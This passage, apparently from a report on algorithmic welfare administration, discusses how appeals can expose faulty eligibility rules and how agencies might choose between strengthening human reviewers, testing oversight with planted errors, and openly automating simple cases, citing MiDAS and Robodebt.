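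### Appeals that reach the rule

In *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, Dedyaev (2026) studied six American systems and argued that appeal is the only built-in way to reverse a welfare system's drift towards control. Other remedies, such as a court order or a scandal, have to come from outside. An effective appeal procedure also makes the agency bear some of the consequences of its own errors.

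Dedyaev thinks the deciding factor is who bears the consequences of an error. With a Los Angeles County system that predicts homelessness, the state bears them, because a wrong prediction mainly means offering help to someone who would have managed without it. Michigan's MiDAS, which searched for fraud in unemployment benefits, instead harmed claimants by falsely accusing tens of thousands of them. A single administrative decision switched MiDAS on, but reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement.

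As Green also stresses, people must appeal after the harm has occurred, and many lack the knowledge or means to do so. The agency can make appealing easier by putting the evidence it used in the refusal letter. If Leila reads "Our records show that you still work at the bakery" rather than just "your income is too high", she knows what to correct. The agency can also accept new evidence on appeal, which South Africa's regulations prohibited.

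The agency should also report each successful appeal to whoever owns the rule. If one in ten of the 435 people appeals, the agency loses about 44 cases a year, or nearly four a month, mostly for the same reason. If three successful appeals on the same ground obliged the owner to search the logs for everyone in that position, the owner would discover the faulty rule within about a month of the first appeal decisions, and the agency could pay the other nine-tenths without waiting for them to complain. Tribunals overturned Robodebt debts for years, but no such obligation existed. The agency would need a clerk to record why each appeal succeeded and money to pay everyone the search identified. It is more likely to resist because of the payments than the record-keeping.

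### Choosing between three strategies

A public body with limited money cannot adopt every safeguard. It could focus on strengthening the official who reviews each case, on proving before launch that the review works, or on removing the official from simple cases and giving claimants better ways to object.

The case for investing in officials is strongest where they know things the system does not. Child welfare staff who have spoken to a family can discount a misleading score, and the hotline staff followed wrong scores less often than right ones. An asylum official who has heard a claimant speak may notice what a summary leaves out. In such work officials are also expected by law to judge the individual case, however good the model is. The strategy is weak where officials have only the records the software has already used, because more training will not help someone check an income figure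 against the same tax record that produced it.

Of the 41 policies in Green's survey, 20 restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 rely on human discretion, and seven require meaningful human involvement without setting a standard for what counts as meaningful. Green would instead require an agency to justify an algorithm, show that its planned oversight works, and win public approval before using it.

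The agency in Leila's case could have tested its oversight with planted errors. Twenty officials working at their normal pace for five days would handle 4,000 files. If 200 of these contained planted errors, officials who each had time for 11 checks a day would catch about 55. The minister would then have read in the briefing that officials catch roughly one error in four, which is very different from reading that an official takes every decision. The test would take 100 working days of staff time, which is small for a system that decides 60,000 applications a year.

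Even after a good result before launch, the agency would need to keep planting errors once the system is in use and report the results to the same people who approved it. Officials who know that researchers are watching may check more carefully than they will a year later, and Amsterdam's model behaved differently in live use than in testing. The agency should also put its existing procedure through the same test. Otherwise a biased or error-prone manual process stays in place because nobody has to justify it.

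The third strategy, which critics of automation often underrate, is to automate suitable cases openly. In the imaginary office, the official spends 116 minutes a day signing 29 files unread, which corrects no errors. If the software issued those decisions, the official could use the time to check 16 files a day instead of 11. Claimants would know that no human had examined their case, and in Britain they would gain the right to demand that a human examine it. It would also be easier for them to challenge the rule in general terms, as the Universal Credit claimants did, because nobody could attribute the result to one official's judgement.

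The gain is largest if the errors are concentrated in the cases that officials keep. If two wrong outputs are spread evenly over 40 files, checking 16 files will find only 0.8 of them on average, and the rest will go out automatically. So the agency again needs testing, this time to know which cases are simple. Robodebt shows the harm that can result when an agency guesses instead.

Agencies should therefore meet Green's demand for proof first, because they need that evidence to choose either of the other strategies responsibly. Officials' time is worth paying for where they demonstrably catch errors. If they don't, and the law leaves no discretion, it is more honest for the agency to apply a public rule with a good appeal process than to have an official sign the decisions.

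Many benefits contain both kinds of case. For the disability allowance, software could grant a claim when the form and the records both show that the applicant qualifies, and send an official every claim where they conflict or where someone asks for a hardship exception. Under that arrangement, an official would have opened Leila's file because her form conflicted with the tax record.
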